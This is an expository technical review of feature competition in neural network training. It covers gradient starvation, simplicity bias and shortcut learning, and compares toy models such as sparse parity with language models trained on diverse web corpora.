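# Feature competition in diverse pretraining data and in isolated toy models

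## What features compete for, and what toy models leave out

Feature competition is the effect that learning one pattern has on learning others when a neural network trains on all of them together. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes step by step until the outputs fit the data. Much of what researchers know about competition comes from toy models, which are small networks trained on synthetic data in which the experimenter has planted a few known patterns. These models often show clean effects. Learning one pattern can block the learning of another, patterns can form regular geometric shapes inside the network, and performance on a task can jump from chance to near-perfect in a short stretch of training. A language model trains on a diverse corpus of web pages, papers and code, which contains far more patterns, with very unequal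 frequencies and many occurring together. It is not obvious which of the clean effects also occur in language models.

### Features, loss and gradient

A feature is a property of the input that helps prediction and that a network may come to represent. For example, "this text is in French" is a feature of a web page. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) mention a reference to a specific famous person as another possible feature. They also found it hard to give a satisfactory definition, and usage still varies. According to *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), researchers who study the insides of trained networks use the word loosely for components that match a human concept, while learning theorists define feature learning through a function built from the network's gradients, without reference to human concepts. A theorem about features in the second sense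 may therefore not apply to features like "this text is in French". A skill is a related unit, the ability to do one identifiable task, such as adding two numbers.

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) that might come next in a text. The loss measures how far off the prediction was, usually as cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. When "Paris" follows "The capital of France is", a model that gave it a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit on that token. At 0.25 the loss is 2 bits, and at 0.99 it is about 0.01 bits. The loss curve that developers watch during training plots the average over many tokens.

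Training can't remove all of this loss. Suppose "She ordered a cup of" continues with "tea" half the time and "coffee" the other half, and nothing earlier in the text settles which. Even a perfect model then has a loss of 1 bit on that word. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) splits the loss exactly into $H(Y|X)$, the uncertainty that remains about the target $Y$ once the input $X$ is known, and an error that training can reduce.

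The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per parameter. Gradient descent, the basic training method, moves every parameter a small step against its slope, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. The model computes a score for each token and converts the scores to probabilities. For cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to the right token's score matters a good deal for competition. With natural logarithms, this slope is $-(1-p)$, where $p$ is the right token's probability. The upward push on the score is 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, which is fifty times weaker. The downward pushes on the wrong tokens' scores add up to the same amount, so they shrink too. As a result, an example the model already predicts well contributes almost nothing to further training.

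Three properties of features recur in what follows. A feature is sparse if it is inactive on most inputs. For example, a feature for "this text is about chess" is inactive on nearly every web page. Two features are correlated if they are active together more often than chance predicts. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) give the words "December" and "Christmas" as an example in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. Finally, feature frequencies often roughly follow a power law, meaning that frequency is proportional to rank raised to a negative power. The classic example is Zipf's law for words. In its simplest form, given in *Zipf’s, Heaps’ and Taylor’s Laws are Determined by the Expansion*, the second most common word occurs half as often as the first, and the third occurs a third as often as the first. If the most common word occurs 60,000 times, the thousandth occurs about 60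 times. The law is approximate. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016) tested three versions of it on more than 30,000 books in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf’s Law in English Texts*, and the most successful version, a pure power law, fitted somewhat over 40% of them.

### The sparse parity task

Skills in text are hard to isolate. Continuing "2534 + 7261 =" takes arithmetic, but it also takes reading digits and recognising that a sum should follow. To study a single skill in isolation, researchers often use sparse parity. The input is a string of $n$ random bits, and the label is "odd" or "even" according to the number of ones in a few fixed positions. If the relevant positions are 2, 5 and 8, the input 01101001 has ones in all three, so the label is "odd". The network must learn from examples which positions matter.

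In the parity task, a guess that is only partly right does no better than chance. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, write each bit as $+1$ or $-1$, so that the parity over a set of positions $S$ becomes a product, $\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i$. For two different sets $S$ and $S'$, the average of $\chi_S(x)\chi_{S'}(x)$ over random inputs is exactly zero, so a guess with two of the three positions right is correct half the time. With $n = 50$ bits and three relevant positions, there are 19,600 candidate sets, and accuracy can't be used to tell which of the wrong ones are close. On the order of $k \log n$ examples, where $k$ is the number of relevant positions, contain enough information to identify the right set, so the difficulty is computational. Training curves on this task typically stay flat for a long time and then drop steeply, which is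 why it is a standard example of sudden learning.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) combines many parity tasks into one dataset, multitask sparse parity. Each input begins with control bits, exactly one of which is on, to indicate the task. If control bit 2 is on and task 2 uses positions 2 and 7, the label is the parity of those two bits, and the other task bits are irrelevant. Task $i$ appears with frequency proportional to $i^{-(\alpha+1)}$, so at $\alpha = 0.4$ the hundredth task is about 630 times rarer than the first. The dataset is a useful intermediate between isolated toy models and diverse pretraining data because one network learns hundreds of skills that are each still cleanly defined, although no example requires more than one of them.

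### Signal, steps and room

"Competition" covers three shortages. One is a shortage of gradient signal on shared examples. Suppose a network learns to separate favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and most of the favourable ones contain "10/10". The wording of the praise also predicts the label but takes longer to learn. Once the network uses the rating to reach a probability of 0.99 on those reviews, the factor $1-p$ in the gradient has fallen to 0.01, and the wording receives hardly any signal from them, however good it is as evidence. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name gradient starvation for frequent features slowing the learning of rarer ones in this way. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defined one feature as starving another if making the first stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second. This happens only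 when the features occur in the same examples, so the rating doesn't reduce the signal that the wording receives from favourable reviews without one.

Skills that never share an example can still compete for progress per optimizer step. *Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this competition to the optimizer, the rule that turns a gradient into a parameter update. Take a network with two parameters, in which a common skill contributes the gradient $(1, 1)$ and a rare skill contributes $(0.1, -0.1)$. The two gradients are at right angles. Plain gradient descent steps against their sum, $(1.1, 0.9)$, which contains both contributions in full, so the network learns the rare skill slowly only because that skill's gradient is small. A sign-based optimizer keeps only the sign of each entry in the sum, so it steps against $(1, 1)$ and the rare skill's contribution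 is lost. Once the network has mastered the common skill and that gradient fades, the signs become $(1, -1)$ and the whole step goes to the rare skill. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, reduces to this sign-based rule at one extreme of its settings.

Capacity, the room a network has for features, is a different kind of limit, and researchers count it in three units:

- **Dimensions.** A layer's internal state is a list of $m$ numbers, which leaves room for $m$ directions at right angles. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) assigns each feature a fraction of a dimension between 0 and 1, and the fractions cannot add up to more than $m$. Superposition, the use of overlapping directions, lets a network represent more than $m$ features anyway.
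- **Parameters.** Michaud and colleagues suppose that every skill costs the same number of parameters, $C$, so that a network with $N$ parameters has room for about $N/C$ skills.
- **Stored information.** *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) puts the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Other measurements, which *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reviews, give 2 bits per parameter when training presents each fact 1,000 times and 1 bit at 100 times. Part of what looks like a limit on room is thus a limit on exposure.

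The remedy depends on the shortage. Deleting "10/10" from the reviews restores the signal for wording but doesn't help a network that has run out of dimensions. A larger network has more dimensions, but the factor $1-p$ is the same at every size. Changing the optimizer can stop a common skill from holding back a rare one, but the two may still overlap in the same layer.

### What the toy models assume

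*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented language model, describes its training data in unusual detail. The developers began with 38.7 billion filtered web documents and removed 67% of them as exact duplicates. After further cleaning, the web pool held 36.5 trillion bytes of text. A model with 7 billion parameters, at 3.6 bits each, could store about 3 billion bytes, so it could not keep most of the detail even with generous compression. The final training mix is 76% web pages, 14% academic documents, 7% code and 0.04% Wikipedia and Wikibooks, with small shares for mathematics and scientific papers.

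Nobody has a list of the features in a diverse pretraining corpus. The nearest substitute comes from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that split a language model's internal activity into many directions, with only a few active at a time. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, counted how often each direction is active in one layer of a small model. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates the noise in text by extrapolating to the loss that no model could remove.

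| | Usual toy model | Web corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Number of features | Two in the theory of gradient starvation; 5 to 400 in the geometric models of Elhage and colleagues; 500 tasks in multitask sparse parity | Unknown. Peter and Søgaard used dictionaries of about 16,000 to 65,000 directions for one layer, but they chose those sizes themselves |
| Frequencies | Often equal; a power law in multitask sparse parity | Roughly a power law, with an even steeper fall among the rarest features |
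| Correlation | Usually none | Strong: "December" with "Christmas", French words with French grammar |
| Redundancy on the same example | One skill per example in sparse parity; two features for one label in starvation models | Varies by token; most tokens appear to draw on several skills |
| Passes over the data | Endless fresh samples, or many passes over a small fixed set | About one pass in *Olmo 3*, with the best web documents repeated up to seven times |
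| Noise in the target | Usually none, so the loss can approach zero | An estimated floor of 0.59 bits per byte; the best model in the comparison reaches 0.64 |

The toy models simplify in different ways. Sparse parity rules out redundancy, while the models of gradient starvation assume it. Since two toy results may depend on opposite assumptions, one should be wary of asking whether "the toy result" holds in text.

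Noise in the training data makes rare features harder to learn. In a noiseless task, the gradient shrinks toward zero once the network predicts every label correctly. In text, the context often doesn't determine the next token, such as whether "tea" or "coffee" follows "a cup of". These tokens keep producing gradients even after the model has learned the correct probabilities. The gradients cancel on average, but they add random variation to each update, which obscures the signal from rare features.

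### Absent, hidden or changed

An effect may appear reliably when a network learns a few isolated features. Does it still occur for an individual feature when the network learns thousands of others at the same time, which differ in frequency and difficulty and many of which are correlated? Would a measurement of the whole model reveal it?

A smooth average loss curve can't show whether abrupt learning is absent or just hidden. If a model learns 1,000 equally common skills, each in one abrupt drop at a different moment, every drop lowers the average loss by only a thousandth of the total improvement, so the curve looks smooth even though no skill was learned gradually. Telling these cases apart requires breaking the average into parts. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) track the loss on individual tokens. Even that can be too coarse, because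 the loss on a token that depends on several skills is itself a kind of average. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) therefore also divides the loss by the direction in which the parameters move.

An effect seen in toy models can also take a different form in a language model. In the simplest toy models, overlap between features only causes interference, so the network arranges them to keep it small. Prieto and colleagues argue that when features are correlated, some of the overlap helps. For example, activity for "December" can help reconstruct "Christmas". Someone searching a language model for the toy geometry might therefore find nothing, even though a related geometry is present in the same layer.

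If a toy-model effect is missing from a language model, that doesn't prove that competition removed it. In Liu and colleagues' example, the same skills can interfere under one optimizer and not under another. In Barak and colleagues' parity experiments, grokking (generalization long after a network has fitted its training data) appears when the training set is small and the network sees it repeatedly, a condition that one pass over web text hardly meets. The choice of metric can make a gradual improvement look sudden. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that findings can vary with the random seed or with slight differences in the training data. The toy result may also be peculiar to the toy model. Elhage and colleagues suspected that their own geometric shapes were "too elegant to be true" of networks in general. A comparison between a two-layer network on parity and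 a language model on web text changes nearly all of these factors at once. To attribute a difference to competition, an experimenter has to keep the network, optimizer, number of passes and metric fixed, and vary only the mixture of features.

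## How an easily learned feature removes the training signal for others

Suppose every dog photo in a training set shows a collar and one in ten also shows a tennis ball, while no cat photo shows either. The ball identifies a dog as reliably as the collar does. Yet a network trained until it classifies all of these photos with near-total confidence may still have low confidence on a photo with a ball and no collar. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* proves an upper limit on that confidence, and the proof shows what happens to the training signal.

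### Frequent features slow down rare ones

The theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer that trains with cross-entropy. Let $a$ be the score that the collar adds in favour of "dog", $b$ the score that the ball adds, and $q$ the fraction of dog photos with a ball. With the network's output weight set to 1 for simplicity, training raises the two scores at these rates:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \frac{1-q}{1+e^{a}} + \frac{q}{1+e^{a+b}}, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = \frac{q}{1+e^{a+b}}$$

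The fractions contain the factor $1-p$, the probability not yet assigned to the right answer. As $a$ grows, $e^{a+b}$ grows too, and the ball's rate falls even if $b$ is close to zero. The collar's score always rises at least $1/q$ times as fast as the ball's, so $b$ can never exceed $qa$ unless the ball starts with an advantage.

If training stops once the network gives every dog photo a probability of 99.99%, $a$ is about 9.2. If one photo in ten has a ball, $b$ is at most 0.92, so the network gives a photo with only a ball a probability of at most 72%. The limit is 99% if half the photos have a ball and 52% if one in a hundred does.

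Rarity explains part of this gap. A feature that appears in a tenth of the examples gets a tenth of the updates, whatever else the network learns. Starvation widens the gap by weakening those updates before the network has learned the feature. The updates never reach zero, so the theorem describes a delay rather than a complete block, but the delay gets longer as the collar's score grows.

The researchers also ran an experiment with 12,500 real photos of cats and 12,500 of dogs. They rescaled the pixel values, which run from 0 to 255, so that those in cat photos lay between 0 and 127 and those in dog photos between 128 and 255. A standard image network then reached 100% accuracy on both the training images and test images rescaled the same way. On the original test images it scored 43.2%, worse than guessing. The researchers concluded that brightness had removed the training signal for all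 the other features.

I would be more careful about two parts of that conclusion.

Shape and brightness were equally frequent, since both appear in every dog photo, but brightness was easier to learn. This is closer to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns first or to rely on them alone. The low score could also come from a network that learned something about shape but gave more weight to brightness.

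### Starvation that outlasts training

*Gradient Starvation* examines what a network has learned by the end of training, rather than how fast it learns. Its opening example uses two crescent-shaped classes of points in a plane. In one version, the crescents interlock slightly, so no straight line separates them, and a network with 500 hidden units learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. In the other, a small shift opens a gap of 0.1 between the classes, and the network separates the points by their horizontal coordinate alone, with a boundary very close to some of them. Longer training, the Adam optimizer and several standard methods against overfitting all failed to restore the curved boundary.

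The shift barely changes the data as a whole, but it removes the few points that the horizontal coordinate misclassifies. Those points had kept producing large gradients, and only the vertical coordinate could reduce those gradients.

To analyse this, the paper treats the network as extremely wide. The output of such a network is almost a linear function of its parameters, $\hat y = \Phi\theta$, where each row of $\Phi$ lists the slopes of the output on one example. Multiplying each row by its label, $+1$ or $-1$, gives a matrix that a singular value decomposition splits into separate directions:

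$$Y\Phi = USV^{T}$$

A feature, in this theory, is one of the directions in $V$. Its strength is the matching number $s_j$ in $S$, and $U_{ij}$ is the weight of feature $j$ in example $i$. The margin $z_i = y_i\hat y_i$ is the score in favour of example $i$'s correct label. The network's response to feature $j$ adds up the margins according to those weights, $r_j = \sum_i U_{ij}z_i$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if strengthening $i$ weakens the final response to $j$:

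$$\frac{d r_j^{*}}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

where the star marks the value at the end of training.

The coupling between features comes from the examples. Write $\alpha_i = 1/(1+e^{z_i})$ for the gradient weight of example $i$, which is again the factor $1-p$. If the loss also includes weight decay, a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on large parameters, the margins at the end of training satisfy

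$$z = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,US^2U^{T}\alpha.$$

The matrix $US^2U^T$ measures how strongly each pair of examples overlaps. When two examples share a strong feature, learning from one raises the other's margin. The higher margin lowers the weight on that example's entire gradient, including the part that would have trained its weaker features.

This coupling disappears if all features are equally strong or if every feature belongs to a single example, because $US^2U^T$ then has no entries that link different examples. The paper's main theorem starts from the second case and adds a little mixing, so that each of two examples consists mostly of one feature and slightly of the other. If feature 1 is the stronger, then $dr_2^*/d(s_1^2)$ is negative, so feature 1 starves feature 2. In a simulation with two data points and heavier mixing, raising the first feature's strength from 2 to 6 while keeping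 the second's at 2 increased the final response to the first feature and decreased the response to the second.

The proof assumes a very wide network, two classes, two features and weak mixing. It also relies on approximations that hold when the network already fits the examples well. The paper argues that the same reasoning applies pair by pair to larger numbers of features, but doesn't prove it. A diverse corpus fits neither of the special cases in which features are uncoupled, because its features differ widely in frequency and recur across many documents. Starvation is therefore plausible there, but this doesn't show how large the effect is. The theorem's features are also directions in parameter space, and one direction may combine several properties that a person would tell apart.

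### A penalty on confidence

The paper's remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the penalty on the parameters with a penalty on the network's outputs:

$$L = \sum_i \log\left(1+e^{-z_i}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \hat y_i^{\,2}$$

A network can lower its loss on an example by becoming more confident in a feature it already uses or by learning another one. The penalty adds more to the loss as confidence grows. $U$ and $S$ cancel in the equations for the gradient weights, so each example's weight changes independently of the others.

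Even with this penalty, the network may not learn every useful feature. The new loss is lowest when all examples have the same moderate margin, about 1.6 if $\lambda = 0.1$. If the easy feature can produce exactly that margin on every example, no gradient remains for a second feature. The penalty helps when the easy feature produces unequal margins and another feature can even them out.

The researchers tested the method on images:

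| Dataset and test | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original test images | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, perturbed images | 30.1% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-100, original test images | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-100, perturbed images | 14.3% | 24.9% |
| Coloured MNIST, reversed colours | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| CelebA, all faces | 94.6% | 91.6% |
| CelebA, worst group | 40.4% | 83.2% |

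CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photos in 10 and 100 categories. The perturbations are slight pixel changes selected by an algorithm to cause errors. The large gains on perturbed images suggest that the boundary moved away from the data, as it did for the crescents.

The task in Coloured MNIST is to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. Colour agrees with the label on 80% of the images in one half of the training data and 90% in the other, but on only 10% of the test images. When the researchers blanked out the digits and left only the colour, a network trained the ordinary way and one trained with spectral decoupling both scored 9.4%, so both had learned colour. The ordinary network was completely confident in its colour-based answers. The network trained with spectral decoupling was less confident, and the shape of the digit could outweigh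 the colour.

However, ordinary training's low score on this dataset isn't good evidence of starvation. In the whole training set, colour agrees with the label about 85% of the time and digit shape 75% of the time. When the two disagree, the best guess on the training data is the label that colour indicates. A predictor that weighed both perfectly would therefore score about 10% on the test images, lower than the 23.7% from ordinary training. Spectral decoupling gives shape more weight than the training data justify, which happens to help on this test.

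In CelebA, a set of celebrity photos, the task is to tell blond from dark hair. Blond men make up only 1,387 of the 162,000 training images, and ordinary training does badly on them. The researchers used a variant of the penalty that pulls the outputs towards a chosen value for each class, and they picked its four settings for the best result on the worst group. They introduced separate settings for each class because blond hair is rarer, so some of the gain may come from correcting that imbalance. For Coloured MNIST, they tuned on the reversed-colour test data, as the comparison methods also did. *Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021) similarly describes tuning one experiment directly on the test images. These results show that the penalty can change which features a network uses, but not that a developer who doesn't know the weak spot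 in advance would find the right settings.

An improvement under spectral decoupling also doesn't prove that starvation was the problem. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) analyses a linear model whose data don't meet the conditions of the starvation theorem. With ordinary training, the model still relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but not elsewhere, and spectral decoupling still helps.

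Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found a limit from the other direction. As the penalty grows, a linear network's relative reliance on its features approaches what squared-error loss would produce, and that solution can favour shortcuts too. For clusters of examples with centres at right angles, the size of the weight on a cluster's direction is

$$w = \frac{\pi\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sigma^2 + \pi\lVert\mu\rVert^2},$$

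where $\pi$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\mu$ its centre and $\sigma^2$ the average variance within clusters. Take two clusters with centres of length 1 and shares of 45% and 5%. If the variance is 0.01, their weights are 0.98 and 0.83. If it is 1, they are 0.31 and 0.05. With noisy data, a frequent feature can dominate even under a loss that doesn't starve the rare one.

### Which examples restore the signal

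This example uses made-up numbers to show what a more varied dataset changes. A network can use two features to predict a yes-or-no label. One is easy to learn, and the other is present in every example and always right, but the network hasn't learned it yet. Under logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, an example with margin $z$ has gradient weight $1/(1+e^z)$. This weight falls from 0.5 at $z=0$ to 0.018 once the easy feature has raised the margin to 4, a decrease of about 28 times.

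Now remove the easy feature from 10% of the examples, so that their margin stays at zero. The average signal for the second feature becomes

$$0.9 \times 0.018 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 0.066.$$

About three quarters of that comes from the 10% of examples that lack the easy feature. Their contribution stays at 0.05 until the network learns the second feature from them, so until then the total can't fall below 0.05, however confident the network becomes on the other examples. In the dog photos, the equivalent would be some pictures with a ball and no collar.

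| Situation in the illustration | Average signal for the second feature |
|---|---|
| The network has learned neither feature | 0.5 |
| Easy feature learned, present in every example | 0.018 |
| Easy feature learned, missing from 1% | 0.023 |
| Easy feature learned, missing from 10% | 0.066 |
| Easy feature wrong on 10%, second feature always right | 0.18 |
| Both features wrong on the same 10% | 0 |

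The last two rows concern uncertain targets. If the easy feature is right 90% of the time, the best probability the model can assign using that feature alone is 0.9. The gradient weight is then 0.1 where the feature is right and 0.9 where it is wrong. A second feature that also gets the exceptions right receives $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$, ten times the signal it would get beside a perfect easy feature. If the second feature fails on the same examples as the first, the two terms have opposite signs and cancel. Uncertainty therefore reduces starvation only for features that explain some of that uncertainty. For example, if "She ordered a cup of" is followed equally often by "tea" and "coffee", an earlier remark that she can't stand coffee gets a strong signal, but a second clue that she is ordering a hot drink gets none on average.

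In web text, most cues are missing from many documents and few of them determine the next token, so other features still get a training signal. Adding more data doesn't help if it always contains the same cue. *Gradient Starvation* discusses a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every diagram. A network that has learned to read the arrows gets almost no further signal about chess. Ten more books with arrows would not change the average signal, but a few game records without arrows would raise it.

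Diversity can also add to the redundancy. Suppose three easy features each suffice on their own, and each is missing from 10% of examples independently of the others. All three are missing from only one example in a thousand, which contributes 0.0005 to the average signal, instead of 0.05 with one easy feature. If a feature is redundant in every example, it gets none of this signal. The training loss doesn't show that the model hasn't learned it, and this becomes visible only when someone uses the model on inputs without the easier cue.

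### Evidence from language models

Few experiments test gradient starvation directly in language models, and some recent papers use the term for something else. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) uses it for a failure in a reinforcement-learning method that compares the score of each answer to a question with the average score of several answers. If all the answers fail, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing, but no feature has displaced another. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) applies the term to frequent, easy tokens, which it describes as having much larger gradients than hard ones. It is hard to see how this could last under cross-entropy loss, since the gradient on a token shrinks as the model learns to predict it.

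The closest test under the original name is Zhao and Du's *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026). They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on synthetic code with variable assignments and arithmetic. To predict a variable, the model must look back to where the code defined it, while tokens such as "=" and ";" follow simple local patterns. Early in training, gradients on the variable tokens stayed small even though the loss was still high, and they surged later. When Zhao and Du blocked the gradients from syntax tokens, or removed those tokens from the data, the model learned the variables sooner. Removing frequent function words had a similar effect in a small natural-language task. Adding noise to the variables' gradients made the model learn the variables later.

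These interventions are good evidence that syntax and variables compete, but the mechanism differs from the one in *Gradient Starvation*. Learning to predict ";" doesn't reduce the loss on a variable name elsewhere in the line. Zhao and Du instead point to attention, the operation that sets how much each earlier token contributes in a transformer. Attention weights add up to 1, and the gradient on a token's attention score is proportional to its current weight. If a syntax token's score is 4 higher than the relevant variable's, the variable's weight is only about 0.018, so the training signal to attend to it is weak even when the prediction is badly wrong.

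Their other explanation is that the loss is much steeper for syntax, so syntax dominates the update. This explanation is incomplete, because in the simplified loss they analyse, a large gradient for syntax doesn't itself slow the learning of the variables under plain gradient descent. It can do so by forcing a smaller step size, or through the way the optimizer rescales updates. Zhao and Du also followed Pythia-160M, a small language model with public training checkpoints, and found that its updates began to align steadily with the relevant links between tokens only after about 20,000 steps. That timing fits their account, but they didn't change Pythia's training data to test what caused the delay.

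An experiment on web text by Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) comes closer to the illustration, although they don't describe it as a test of starvation. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, they placed each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. The domain is an easy cue to subject and style, which a model would otherwise have to infer from the words. They trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens and tested them without domains on ten tasks. A model that had always seen the domain in training averaged 50.3%, compared with 55.7% for a model trained without domains. When 10% of the training data lacked the domain, the average was 56.4%.

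This pattern would appear if the documents without a domain restored the missing signal. But a model that has never seen a document without a domain may do badly just because the format is unfamiliar, and a small share of ordinary documents would fix that too. Gao and colleagues ran each condition once. To separate the two explanations, someone could keep the header during testing but replace the domain with an uninformative one that the model had also seen in training.

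In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) controlled the format in this way and found that omitting cues from some training sequences doesn't always solve the problem. They generated sequences from 32 artificial grammars, which differed in five two-way choices of rules. In half of the training sequences, labels at the start revealed some or all of these choices. The other half, and all the test sequences, had blank markers in the same positions. Given a five-token prompt, a model trained without labels continued the sequence grammatically 81% of the time. A model trained with three of the five labels in half its data did so 7% of the time, and one trained with all five did so 0% of the time. With a 25-token prompt, the differences largely disappeared.

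Half the data had no labels, which by the arithmetic of the illustration should have left plenty of signal for inferring the grammar from the text. One possible reason it didn't is that this skill hardly affects the loss. When labels were absent, Higuchi and colleagues measured almost identical next-token losses in all the models, even at the fifth token, where the models differed most in grammatical accuracy. If inferring the grammar early lowers the loss so little, the gradient for learning it is weak even in examples without an easier cue.

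## Which of two predictive features a network learns

When two features both appear in every example, their predictivity and availability affect which one a network learns first. Gradient starvation doesn't explain this order. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. Suppose a network learns to tell cows from camels, and a green background goes with the label "cow" in 95% of the photos, while the animal's shape is always right. Shape is more predictive, but the background is probably more available because its colour fills most of the picture. In these terms, simplicity bias is a preference for the more available feature, sometimes even when it is less predictive.

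A network that answers "camel" for a cow on sand may not represent the animal's shape at all, or it may represent the shape but give it too little weight in the answer. To test whether a network uses a feature, researchers change that feature in the input and check whether the answer changes. To test whether the network represents the feature, they freeze the network and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the feature from the network's internal activity. If the network already represents the shape, changing a few weights near the output can correct the answers, but otherwise the network has to learn the shape first.

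### Digits joined to vehicles

The best-known evidence for an all-or-nothing preference comes from Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They joined MNIST handwritten digits to CIFAR-10 photos, so that every image in one class combined a 0 with a car and every image in the other combined a 1 with a truck. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers use such artificial images because they lack a general definition of a feature, and the two features in these images are clear.

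After training the networks, Shah and colleagues replaced the digit in each test image with a randomly chosen one. Accuracy fell to chance for all four network designs. Replacing the vehicle instead had no effect, even on the networks' confidence. The vehicles were learnable, since one of the designs reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicle photos alone. A replication in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) gave nearly the same result, with 48.05% accuracy after randomizing the digits and 99.85% after randomizing the photos.

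To define simplicity exactly, Shah and colleagues also built synthetic data in which each feature is a single number. A linear feature needs one threshold to separate the classes. In a "slab" feature, the classes occupy alternating bands along the number line, so five bands require four thresholds. When the data contained one linear feature and 249 five-band features, all perfectly predictive, a network with 2,000 hidden units used only the linear one. For a simpler dataset with one linear and one three-band feature, Shah and colleagues proved that the weights on the three-band feature hardly move from their small starting values, so the network doesn't learn that feature.

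Networks still relied on the linear feature when it was less predictive than the seven-band features. In another dataset, the linear feature carried no information on 10% of the examples, so a network using it alone could reach only 95% accuracy. Each seven-band feature predicted the label on every example, and networks trained on those features alone reached 100%. When the linear feature was also present, networks did not use the seven-band features and scored about 95% on test data.

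Accuracy on the training data was between 98% and 99.9%, so the networks had probably memorised many of the uninformative 10% of examples. Once memorised, these examples would produce little further gradient, and so a weaker signal for learning the bands than one would expect. Memorising exceptions is easier when training repeats the same examples many times than in a single pass over a web corpus.

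### Setting predictivity and availability separately

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested which features networks use and which they represent, measuring both in the same networks. Half of the 32 input bits encoded an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the other half encoded a hard feature that requires XOR, which checks whether exactly one of two bits is on. The networks relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard feature matched it 90% of the time. Networks that did not use the hard feature mostly did not represent it either. A probe could read it reliably only from networks that used it, and nonlinear probes did little better.

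They found a weaker form of this in images of coloured, textured shapes. When colour and shape both determined the label, a probe could read colour almost perfectly but shape much less well. In some layers, shape was even harder to read than before training. Likewise, when shape and texture both determined the label, a probe could read shape better than texture. This order of colour, shape, then texture matched how easily a probe could read each feature from an untrained network, so a researcher can estimate availability before training.

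Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, built a dataset in which they could set the two properties independently. Each example starts from two numbers, $z_s$ for the shortcut and $z_c$ for the core feature, which is the more predictive one. Each number follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on $+\mu$ for one label and $-\mu$ for the other. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label. This is 90% if $\mu$ is 1.28 and 85% if $\mu$ is 1.04. The network receives a vector of 100 numbers,

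$$x = \alpha_s z_s w_s + \alpha_c z_c w_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut larger in the input without making it more informative.

Even the best possible classifier makes some use of a shortcut that carries extra information, so the researchers defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus that classifier's. When the core feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, amplifying the shortcut 64 times as much as the core feature produced a clear bias that increased with network depth. Linear networks showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, was enough to produce a bias.

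Their theory describes very wide networks with one hidden layer, and assumes little variation within each class. A linear network is then equally sensitive to both features, whatever their amplification. With an approximation to ReLU units, the network is more sensitive to the shortcut if

$$\alpha_s^2\mu_s^2 > \alpha_c^2\mu_c^2.$$

With predictivities of 85% and 90%, this happens once the shortcut's amplification is more than about 1.24 times the core feature's. The condition gives only the direction of the bias, which may be small because the difference first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure.

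The result for linear networks is consistent with the earlier finding by Lim and colleagues that a frequent shortcut can dominate such a network. This is because Lim and colleagues measure total reliance on a shortcut, while Hermann and colleagues measure only reliance beyond the statistical optimum.

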